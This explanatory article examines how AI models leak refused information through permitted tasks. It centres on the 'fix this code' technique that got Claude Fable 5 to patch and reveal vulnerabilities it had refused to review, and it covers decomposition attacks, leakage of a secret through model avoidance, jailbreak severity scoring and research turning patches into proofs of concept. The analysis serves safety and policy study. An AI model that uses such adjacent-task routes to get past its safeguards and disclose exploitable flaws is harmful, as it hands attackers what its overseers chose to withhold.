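# How refused information can leak through tasks an AI model is allowed to do

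## Why a permitted task can give away what a refusal withholds

Developers want large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests when an answer could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a weapon. But the information withheld in one refusal is usually relevant to other requests too. For example, a model that won't list the security flaws in a program may still repair the program, and anyone who compares the repaired version with the original can see where the flaws were. The repair is an adjacent task, meaning a permitted task whose answer contains, or lets the user infer, what the refused task would have revealed.

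Programmers knew a version of this problem long before chatbots existed, because a published fix points to the flaw it repairs. Now a single system must both withhold details of the flaw and fix it. Much of the evidence comes from software security, so some of that field's terms are needed.

### Where a refusal comes from

Some refusals come from the model itself, because its developers trained it to turn down harmful requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the company's older version of this training, in which the model either complied in full or declined based on the user's prompt.

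Other refusals come from a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it flags as harmful. Claude Fable 5 has both kinds of refusal, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model instead, which is called a fallback. Programmers who build on Anthropic's models can tell the two kinds of refusal apart. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, while a classifier's refusal arrives with a machine-readable code and usually a label for the policy category, such as "cyber".

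The layers also fail separately. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken its safeguards. Anthropic replied that coaxing a model past its own refusals leaves the classifiers running, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. That is a fair point about determined coaxing, but it matters less for adjacent tasks, where the user has no refusal to get past because the request is plainly for a repair.

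### Flaws, patches and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The definitions collected in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also cover weaknesses that someone might trigger by accident. Each publicly catalogued vulnerability has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. A patch is a change to the software that fixes the flaw.

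A proof of concept is an input that triggers a flaw in a program, for instance by making the program crash. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that it proves its maker has located the flaw, understands what triggers it and can trigger it on demand. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as control of the machine.

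A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about. An N-day is one already disclosed or patched but still present on some systems because their owners have not installed the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation. During that gap, an attacker can compare the software before and after the patch to see what changed, which is called patch diffing. Xiao and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" for this reason, and consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days.

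### A repair of one line

One of the oldest kinds of software flaw shows why a patch can lead someone to the flaw it fixes. MITRE, a US nonprofit, keeps a catalogue of common software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-120* describes the classic buffer overflow, in which a program copies input into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. The entry's simplest example is a program that reserves space for a 20-character last name and then accepts one with 24 characters. In an alert issued with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) still described the flaw as prevalent.

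Suppose a function, written in the programming language C, copies a user's name into a space of 64 bytes:

```c
void store_name(const char *name) {
    char space[64];
    strcpy(space, name);
    /* ... */
}
```

The command `strcpy` copies the whole name, however long it is. The repair adds one line above it:

```c
    if (strlen(name) >= 64) return;
```

In words: if the name has 64 characters or more, stop here. (C uses one byte to mark where a text ends, so the longest name that fits has 63.)

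The new line has no comment and no reference to security or a vulnerability. But anyone who has both versions and can read a line of C can tell which function had the problem, which input it failed to check and how long an input is too long. They also know that every copy of the program without this line still lacks the check.

Writing the repair another way would not hide which names cause the fault. The programmer could use a copying command that stops at the limit, or cut the name short before copying it, but any repair would still change how the program treats long names and leave short names alone. A repair must change the program's behavior in exactly the cases where it went wrong, so comparing the old behavior with the new reveals those cases.

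The line shows that this function lacked a check, but not that an outsider could have exploited the gap. Programmers often add checks out of caution, and another part of the program may already have rejected long names before they reached this function. The engineering association IEEE notes more generally that a vulnerability does no harm unless an attacker can use it and has a path to reach it.

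Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has designed its procedures around this kind of leak. Its guide *Fixing Security Bugs* warns developers that people watch code changes as they come in, and it lists "patches with an obvious fix" among the things that can disclose a vulnerability before users have the update. A companion guide, *Security Bug Approval Process*, tells developers not to write comments that point to a security issue any more than the code changes already do, which implies that the changes themselves point to it. According to the guide, obscuring a patch used to slow attackers down effectively, but AI tools can now analyze most potential fixes without human help and work out the underlying flaw. Mozilla therefore relies mainly on getting fixes to users quickly.

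An AI model asked to repair the 64-byte function would write much the same line. The user doesn't have to wait for a public patch, because they have both the faulty code they supplied and the corrected code the model returns. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris reports a case of this kind, in which Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues and then agreed to fix it.

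### Three ways for information to escape

Writing a test, like repairing a flaw, can produce the refused content. A programmer who fixes a flaw normally also writes a test to confirm that the fix works, and the test has to recreate the condition that used to cause the problem. Mozilla advises developers to leave tests out when they send a sensitive patch to its publicly visible test servers, because the tests often show the exact nature of the problem.

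Information can also leak in pieces. Someone who refuses to state the total of a budget but reads out each item has given the total to anyone who adds them up. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies the equivalent for language models, now commonly called a decomposition attack, in which a user gets help with a refused question by asking several others that each look harmless. Unlike in the repair, no single answer need contain the refused content. This matters a great deal for safeguards, because the user, or a second model working for the user, can combine the answers where the first model's filters cannot check the result.

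The last route is the refusal itself. A clerk who keeps a secret list of names might answer "no" when asked about a name that is not on the list and "I can't comment" when asked about one that is. Someone who asks about enough names can work out the list, although the clerk has never confirmed an entry. An AI system's refusals can reveal a little information in the same way, since a user who receives the label "cyber" learns how the system classed the request. In practice, a block is weak evidence that there was anything to hide, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless.

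A model can also leak a secret while answering requests that have nothing to do with it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then gave the models ordinary, unrelated requests and trained a separate program to guess the secret from the replies. With two-digit secrets, the program recovered both digits every time for two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, where a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries, it was right 82% of the time for Opus.

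The proposed explanation is that the models avoid the protected value. If a number that should occasionally appear in a model's output never does, its absence reveals it. Across the eight models, those that avoided the value more strongly also tended to leak more (a rank correlation of 0.95). A more detailed instruction to keep the secret also made the number easier to recover from Opus. When the instruction was a terse one-line order, the guessing program did no better than chance on each digit, but when it was a long and detailed policy, the program got 64% of the digits right.

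These figures are the best results across many prompts and several guessing methods, and two of the eight models gave away nothing useful about the longer secrets. The person guessing also had to know how many digits the secret had. The experiment shows that a model can correctly refuse in words every time and still reveal the information. It does not show that a model's silence about a flaw in a program would reveal where the flaw is, because the secret in the experiment, unlike such a flaw, was a specific value that someone had given the model and marked as protected.

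### How this differs from disguise

The familiar way to defeat a refusal is to disguise the request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test of AI safeguards, uses this approach. Its testers first record how the system responds to an openly hazardous request. Then they keep the hazard the same but change how the request is presented, for example by wrapping it in role-play or encoding the text, and see whether the system behaves worse.

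A safeguard that understood every request perfectly would catch the disguised ones, because it would recognize the hazardous request each one hides. Perfect understanding wouldn't help with a request to repair the 64-byte function, which has no other request hidden in it. It also wouldn't help with harmless-looking pieces if the safeguard checks them one at a time, or with information revealed by a refusal, which exists only because the safeguard worked. Research that makes models harder to fool is valuable, but it addresses disguised requests rather than these leaks.

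A person who asks for a repair only to learn where the flaw is does disguise their purpose, but that purpose is not in the text of the request. A maintainer who wants to fix the bug and an attacker who wants to find it can send the same code with the same words. Telling them apart takes knowledge from outside the request, such as who the user is, whose code it is or what else the user has asked.

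Whether an adjacent task counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition. If a jailbreak is a transformed version of a hazardous request, as in the MLCommons test, an honest repair request is not one. Anthropic defines jailbreaks more broadly, as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, so the result can matter more than the wording. Moussouris rejects the label for the Fable 5 case, arguing that the prompts were defensive requests and the model did what defenders need it to do. Glukhov and colleagues avoid this disagreement by focusing on users who succeed when they learn something, even if the model never produces the forbidden output that a jailbreaker seeks.

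### Revealing information and helping an attacker

Information or a skill is dual use if it serves both protective and harmful purposes. OpenAI's example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a July 4th show or from someone building explosives. OpenAI trained newer models to judge the safety of the answer more than the intent behind the question, so a model can give general guidance and leave out the details that would make it dangerous. OpenAI reports that this works better than all-or-nothing refusal on dual-use questions. It seems unlikely to help with the 64-byte function, though, because a patch that leaves out the detail identifying the flaw no longer repairs it.

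Whether a model helped an attacker by revealing a flaw depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Uplift is what a user gains from a model beyond what other available tools already provide. A draft scale from Anthropic for grading jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability from December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding Log4Shell that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The same trick with the same output would score zero today, because every security scanner now detects the vulnerability.

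Even a flaw that no other tool would have found may be of limited use to an attacker. If a model reports one real flaw among many false ones, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick it out, so Anthropic's scale lowers the score. The attacker must also turn the flaw into a working exploit, find systems that still have it, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

A model can also give uplift without revealing anything secret. Anyone can inspect a published patch, but patch diffing used to be slow work for specialists, and Xiao and colleagues note that the delay gave defenders time to roll out their updates. A model that does the same work in an hour reveals nothing new, but it may still help an attacker a great deal. Saying that the information was already public is therefore an incomplete defense unless it also accounts for the time and skill the attacker would otherwise have needed.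 Anthropic's main argument about the Fable 5 report, that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, is stronger because it compares Fable 5 with tools that do the same work. But that argument addresses only uplift, and doesn't change the fact that the model gave information through one task that it had refused through another.

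## The "fix this code" case: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The repair request that Moussouris describes led the US government to restrict the release of a leading AI model for the first time, and Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for more than two weeks. Journalists, officials and the companies involved have documented those weeks in detail, but the record is weakest on the technical report that prompted these events. Amazon researchers wrote the report, and Amazon does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026, so the public knows its contents mainly through Anthropic and one outside reader.

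### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, a program in which trusted companies use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public in April because the model could find unknown vulnerabilities and chain them into complete attacks by itself. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore reach a capability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

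Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that same week. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards and that the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

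The next afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could have access to either model. US export rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

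Anthropic's technical staff then went to Washington for talks. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who shouldn't have them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

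### What the researchers did

Moussouris runs a company that helps organizations handle reports of security flaws. Anthropic privately showed her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. She briefly describes its design in her Luta Security post. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws that had CVE numbers, and added new code with planted flaws. They gave the code to three Anthropic models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, and first asked for a security review, which Fable 5 refused to do. When they instead told the models to "fix this code", Fable 5 produced patches. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

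By her account, the two requests contained the same code and differed only in wording, so the code alone can't explain the refusal. In *'Fix this code'*, Kahn (2026) points out that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in someone else's program.

Repairing a planted flaw correctly is better evidence than repairing a well-known one that a model worked out the problem from the code. The model might have seen the published fix for a well-known flaw during training, but it can't have read about a flaw that somebody has only just written. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic has said how many flaws of each kind the researchers used, how many Fable 5 repaired, or how often it changed code that had nothing wrong with it. The last number matters a lot to an attacker, who would have to separate repairs of real flaws from needless edits.

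Some officials distrusted Moussouris as a reviewer. Kahn repeats an Axios report that quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying it saw her as a "radical Democrat". She told *The Atlantic*, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The blogger thezvi wrote a few days later, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, that he had seen nobody claim she was lying or mistaken about the report. That is reassuring, but almost nobody else can read the report to check her summary.

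### Where the accounts differ

On the night of the withdrawal, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The two statements are compatible, but the first leaves out the detail most likely to worry a government. It isn't clear why, since Anthropic had already reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. "Previously known" is also an odd description of planted flaws known only to the people who planted them.

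Moussouris mentions only scripts that test patches, not an exploit. She and Anthropic may be describing the same thing, because a working test of a patch also shows how to trigger the flaw. If so, the code was probably a proof of concept and not a tool for taking over a machine, but nobody who has read the report has confirmed this. The accounts also differ on who did the work, since Anthropic says the model produced the demonstration and Moussouris stresses the manual steps.

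A government official described a larger problem, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. This was right in a sense, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so any answer that gets past Fable 5's classifiers comes from Mythos. But the description also suggests that only Mythos could have given the answer, which Anthropic denies.

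The government may also have had more evidence than Amazon's report. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday and Friday, but what they said is not public. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei declined, and that the government issued the order "reluctantly". An official told Axios that the conversations went on for hours early on Friday. The Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which the company got a deadline but no details of the threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another official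 complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Both claims could be true, since Anthropic had written at the launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions". It isn't clear who asked for the test. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while a White House official told WIRED that Amazon tests such models regularly because Fable runs on its systems. thezvi guesses that the White House asked whether anyone could get any cyberattack information out of Fable 5, and that Amazon truthfully showed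 that someone could. If so, the test set a very low bar, because almost any capable coding model will reveal something about a flaw when it repairs one.

### The government's concern

Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none of them passed the bar set by Mythos.

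Together these statements make a reasonable argument. Mythos can do things no other model can, and only the safeguards keep those capabilities from the public. Someone then showed that a three-word request gets past a safeguard. Until someone proved otherwise, a cautious official might assume that the dangerous capabilities were exposed. The official might not care that the demonstration involved minor flaws, since the researchers had picked the code. thezvi, who opposed the order, illustrated the argument this way: if a bear escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, the problem is still that the bear is out. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

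The argument assumes that if the safeguards fail in one place, they fail everywhere. Anthropic says it designed them to avoid this. The classifiers block some work that is probably harmless as a safety margin, so a user who gets past them may gain access only to that work and not to dangerous tasks. The company called the Amazon finding a borderline case of this kind. Officials had no obligation to accept that account, but they haven't published any evidence that the technique gave access to dangerous tasks. Just Security noted at the time that the government had not made public the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

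The leak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had expanded the list of organizations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. That suspicion would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users had little need to get around safeguards. It also makes the order's severity a poor guide to how serious the leak was.

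The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Reuters reports that the Commerce Department was using a power from a 2018 export control law for the first time. Export control experts pointed out that users reach these models over the internet without receiving a copy, and the regulations don't control that kind of access.

### What other models could do

Anthropic's main reply was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It gave the same task to other models and reported the results on June 30. Less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had. For the single demonstration of exploitation, every model that Anthropic tested could match Fable 5. There were eight of them:

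- from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- from Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.7

Anthropic names the three models in the first comparison only as examples, so it isn't clear whether smaller models, such as Haiku 4.5, also found every flaw or could only write the demonstration.

Anthropic ran these tests itself when it badly needed this result, and its post does not give the prompts or the number of attempts. There are still some reasons to believe the result. Amazon and the government were reviewing the same evidence with Anthropic and were well placed to object. The original experiment also included Opus, and Moussouris mentions a refusal only from Fable 5, which fits Anthropic's claim that other public models find these flaws without any bypass. Security professionals who use the other models every day said much the same.

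Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter over the weekend after the withdrawal, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" and addressed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. More than 80 people had signed by Sunday, June 14, and nearly 150 by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) two days later. According to SC Media, the signatories argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which shouldn't count as an offensive capability, and that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could do similar work. Their judgment is more useful on what these tools can do in general than on what Amazon found, because by Moussouris's account her colleagues had not read the report.

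The signatories and Anthropic also wanted the same outcome for partly conflicting reasons. The letter describes Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, while Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. The signatories' view implies that the government was wrong to single out Mythos. If Anthropic is right, the government had a real capability to protect, and the dispute is about whether people could reach it by asking the model to "fix this code".

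### Moussouris's argument and the new classifier

Moussouris also claimed that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed". She argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it, explain why the fix matters and write a test to confirm that it worked. A model that refuses to do this for security flaws is worse at repairing software. Meanwhile, attackers can use foreign and open-weight models, which anyone can download and US export controls can't reach. Stamos made a similar point about the precedent, telling Axios that the government had decided "American models can't do defensive security research".

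Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier within about two weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

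So it is possible to block the request. But Moussouris had also predicted that any attempt to do so would weaken the model for defense. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which supports her prediction. Her claim holds if a "meaningful" fix must leave defenders no worse off, but not if it only has to stop the leak.

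The 99% applies only to the specific technique in the report, so even the second kind of success is narrower than it appears. Anthropic gave no figure for other permitted tasks that might reveal the same flaws, though that figure would be more important for assessing leaks through adjacent tasks.

Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration in Anthropic's own comparison. A blocked user could therefore probably still learn where the flaws in Amazon's report are. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding only what Fable 5 can do and weaker models cannot. But it means the 99% figure measures how often the classifier keeps Fable 5 from answering, not how often the user fails to get the information.

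### Scoring a jailbreak

Much of the June dispute was about whether the finding was serious, and the two sides had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic outlined a scoring method on June 30 and in early July published a fuller draft developed with its Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

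An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may then raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, but may not lower it. A capability gain of zero overrides the other rules, so the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or widespread the technique is.

The table lists the axes and how each applies to the Amazon technique. The last column is an interpretation of the draft, not an official score, although Anthropic has said it considers the jailbreaks reported up to June 30 minor.

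| Axis | What raises the score | The "fix this code" technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or types of attack. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws, but all for one kind of task |
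| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs little effort or prompting skill to produce a working attack. | High for the request itself, lower for the manual steps that followed |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find. | Full marks, at least since Moussouris described it in June |

On this reading the technique is CJS-0, and that rating depends entirely on the first row, capability gain. If a later test showed even a small gain, the other three axes would also count, and a technique that consists of three published words would do badly on at least one of them. The finding could then go from no severity to a level that demands a response. This makes the comparison with other models very important, and in this case only the developer has carried it out.

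Moussouris gave the impossibility of a fix as a reason for the government to leave the model alone. Under Anthropic's draft scale, the same fact would make a harmful jailbreak more severe, because the reasons for raising a level include exploiting a fundamental capability and taking a long time to patch. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because she thinks the behavior is useful and the draft's rule concerns behavior already found to be harmful. Still, "this can't be fixed" doesn't favor either side until someone has settled whether there is any harm.

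### A baseline that moves

One objection to the zero rule is that its baseline keeps moving. If severity depends on what other tools can do, the score for the same behavior falls whenever a competitor releases a better model. Developers could then treat increasingly dangerous behavior as minor by pointing to one another's models.

Anthropic acknowledges that the score can change over time, and illustrates this with Log4Shell, where the same output scores high in December 2021 and zero today. But Log4Shell now has patches, so defenders have caught up along with attackers. If three rival models could all find a flaw that nobody has yet repaired, each model's capability gain could be zero by the same logic, even though the flaw would be as dangerous as when only one of them could find it.

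The baseline is still the right one for the decision the government faced in June. If an attacker can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop the attacker and takes a tool away from defenders. But a score of zero does not show that the behavior is safe, and it should not be read that way when judging how much danger the whole industry is creating.

The score also depends on which tools are included in the comparison. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's comparison were its own, so a developer can lower the scores of future jailbreaks of its models by releasing capable models now. A model that anyone can download is a firmer baseline than one its developer could later restrict. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the draft also allows a technique to count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires,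 so a developer can't dismiss a jailbreak just because an expert with other tools could eventually have achieved the same result.

Four days before Anthropic's outline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed its own four axes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026): universality (how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on), depth (whether it works in a single exchange or through long autonomous tasks), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce it). Already-available capabilities rank low under "unlocks" as well, so this scheme's baseline also moves as more capabilities become available.

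The bigger difference is who does the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models across the industry. Outside testers have their own reasons to want someone other than the developer in charge. Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the labs listen to reports but contest their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic built the safeguards, ran the comparison and led the drafting of the scale.

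In the autumn, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed an industry-wide rating system for jailbreaks modeled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four axes.

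### The experiment that is missing

The Amazon report is good evidence that a widely released model, with the strongest safeguards its developer had ever applied, refused to identify flaws and then revealed them by repairing the code. It is much weaker evidence of danger. All eight models that Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, which supports the claim that Fable 5 gave no uplift on these particular flaws. But because every model succeeded, the results don't show which models are more capable or what would have happened with harder flaws. If Fable 5 had received code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, it might have revealed the flaw by repairing it, or the classifiers might have stopped it.

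thezvi proposed a way to find out. Take valuable, real-world code that is still unpatched, in which Mythos has found and exploited a vulnerability that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Have one person attack it with Fable 5 and the "fix this code" technique, without knowing in advance where the flaw is or what it looks like, and have others try with the two weaker models. If the person with Fable 5 does better, the technique gives real uplift and the government had a point. If not, the case for the order is much weaker.

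Nobody appears to have published such a test. A reliable one would need more than one piece of code, and its result would apply only to Fable 5 and the classifiers it had at the time. Anthropic has since changed those classifiers, so probably only Anthropic could still test the model as it was in June.

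## Experiments on turning patches back into the flaws they repair

The "fix this code" request is a worry only if someone can work out a flaw from its repair. This is easy with a one-line fix to a 64-byte function, but real fixes are often much longer, and many reach users only as compiled programs, which contain machine instructions instead of readable code. Researchers have tested since 2008 how much of a flaw someone can recover from a real fix, and in 2026 several groups gave the job to language models. Their main experiments start from fixes that the software's maintainers had already released, so they test only the second step in the Amazon case, from the fix to the flaw, and not the first, from the faulty code to the fix.

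### Patch diffing before language models

Patch diffing, or working out the details of a flaw from its patch, became common once the people who found flaws stopped publishing all the details themselves. According to Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), full disclosure had angered users because attackers could use the details before anyone had time to update.

Some of these people were defenders. The people who discovered the Windows flaw behind Blaster, a worm that spread in 2003, refused to say how the flaw worked. Engineers who built an intrusion-prevention product needed to know what an attack would look like to block it, so they reconstructed the flaw from Microsoft's patch. By 2008 Errata Security was doing this a couple of times a month. It expected that someone would have a working exploit for any major flaw within 24 hours of the patch.

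This was skilled manual work. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, asked whether a program could do it instead, and they gave the problem an exact form. Take a program P, its patched version P′, and a test φ that labels each run of a program safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x such that

φ(P(x)) = unsafe, but φ(P′(x)) = safe.

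The input must break the old version but not the new one. For the 64-byte function, any name of 64 characters or more works. The second condition links the input to the flaw the patch was meant to fix. An input that breaks both versions exposes either a different flaw or a gap in the repair.

Brumley and colleagues focused on flaws that a programmer fixes by adding a missing check. They reported success on five Microsoft programs, and each took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes, including the time to compare the two versions. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five. Their system couldn't handle some repairs, such as one that enlarges the storage space instead of checking the input. Five chosen cases are weak evidence of how often the approach would work, but the researchers did not claim that it always would. They argued that defenders should assume attackers could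 do the same.

Errata Security objected to the word "exploit". Brumley and colleagues applied it to any input that fails the safety test, so a crash was enough. They also took control of three of the programs, but only by launching the attack repeatedly. Errata Security divided the work of turning a patch into a reliable exploit into five steps and complained that the paper automated only one, which was usually the quickest. The difference between triggering a flaw and making use of it is just as important in the newer studies.

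Language models came into this research much later. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on 15 flaws that were already public. The agents were models that could use tools such as a terminal and a web browser. When given the CVE description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five tries, and 40% of its individual runs succeeded. Nine other models and two open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw, although it correctly identified five.

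The 2008 system handled only one class of flaw, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Fang and colleagues also gave their agent descriptions of flaws rather than patches, and the agent could search the web, where it might have found further help. But the drop from 13 to one shows that in 2024 GPT-4 could often attack a flaw when given a description of it, but rarely without one. The 2026 studies test whether a patch can replace that description.

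### Recovering the flaw

The largest test on a single piece of software used the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on cloud servers, phones and much else. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 kernel flaws from a Google program that pays researchers for demonstrating attacks, so all 100 were known to be exploitable. For each flaw, the agent received the fix with its commit message (the programmer's short note explaining the change), the kernel's source code and a virtual machine for testing, but no internet access. It succeeded if it made the unpatched kernel crash, and the researchers checked by hand that each crash in their main run came from the right flaw.

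OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws in a single run, averaging about $4 and 19 minutes per flaw. A second run reproduced 52, bringing the total to 63 different flaws. A third attempt at the remaining flaws reproduced one more, and further attempts reproduced none.

Memory of published exploits doesn't seem to explain much of the model's success on this test. Of the 100 fixes, 42 were newer than the model's training data, and it reproduced 52% of those, compared with 59% of the older ones. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

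Anthropic published its own study on June 8, the day before it released Fable 5. Xiao and colleagues tested six of the company's models on 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. For each fix, the models received the code change, the name of the affected component, a severity rating, and copies of the software from before and after the fix. They didn't get the maintainers' test for the change, the public advisory, or the original bug report. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the older copy and not the newer one, the condition Brumley and colleagues had written down 18 years earlier.

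Given three attempts at each flaw, Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had kept from the public in April, produced a valid proof of concept for 14 of the 18. It produced 13 of them within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 11 flaws and the older Opus 4.5 on two. In tests with 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview solved seven of the flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 did so for one.

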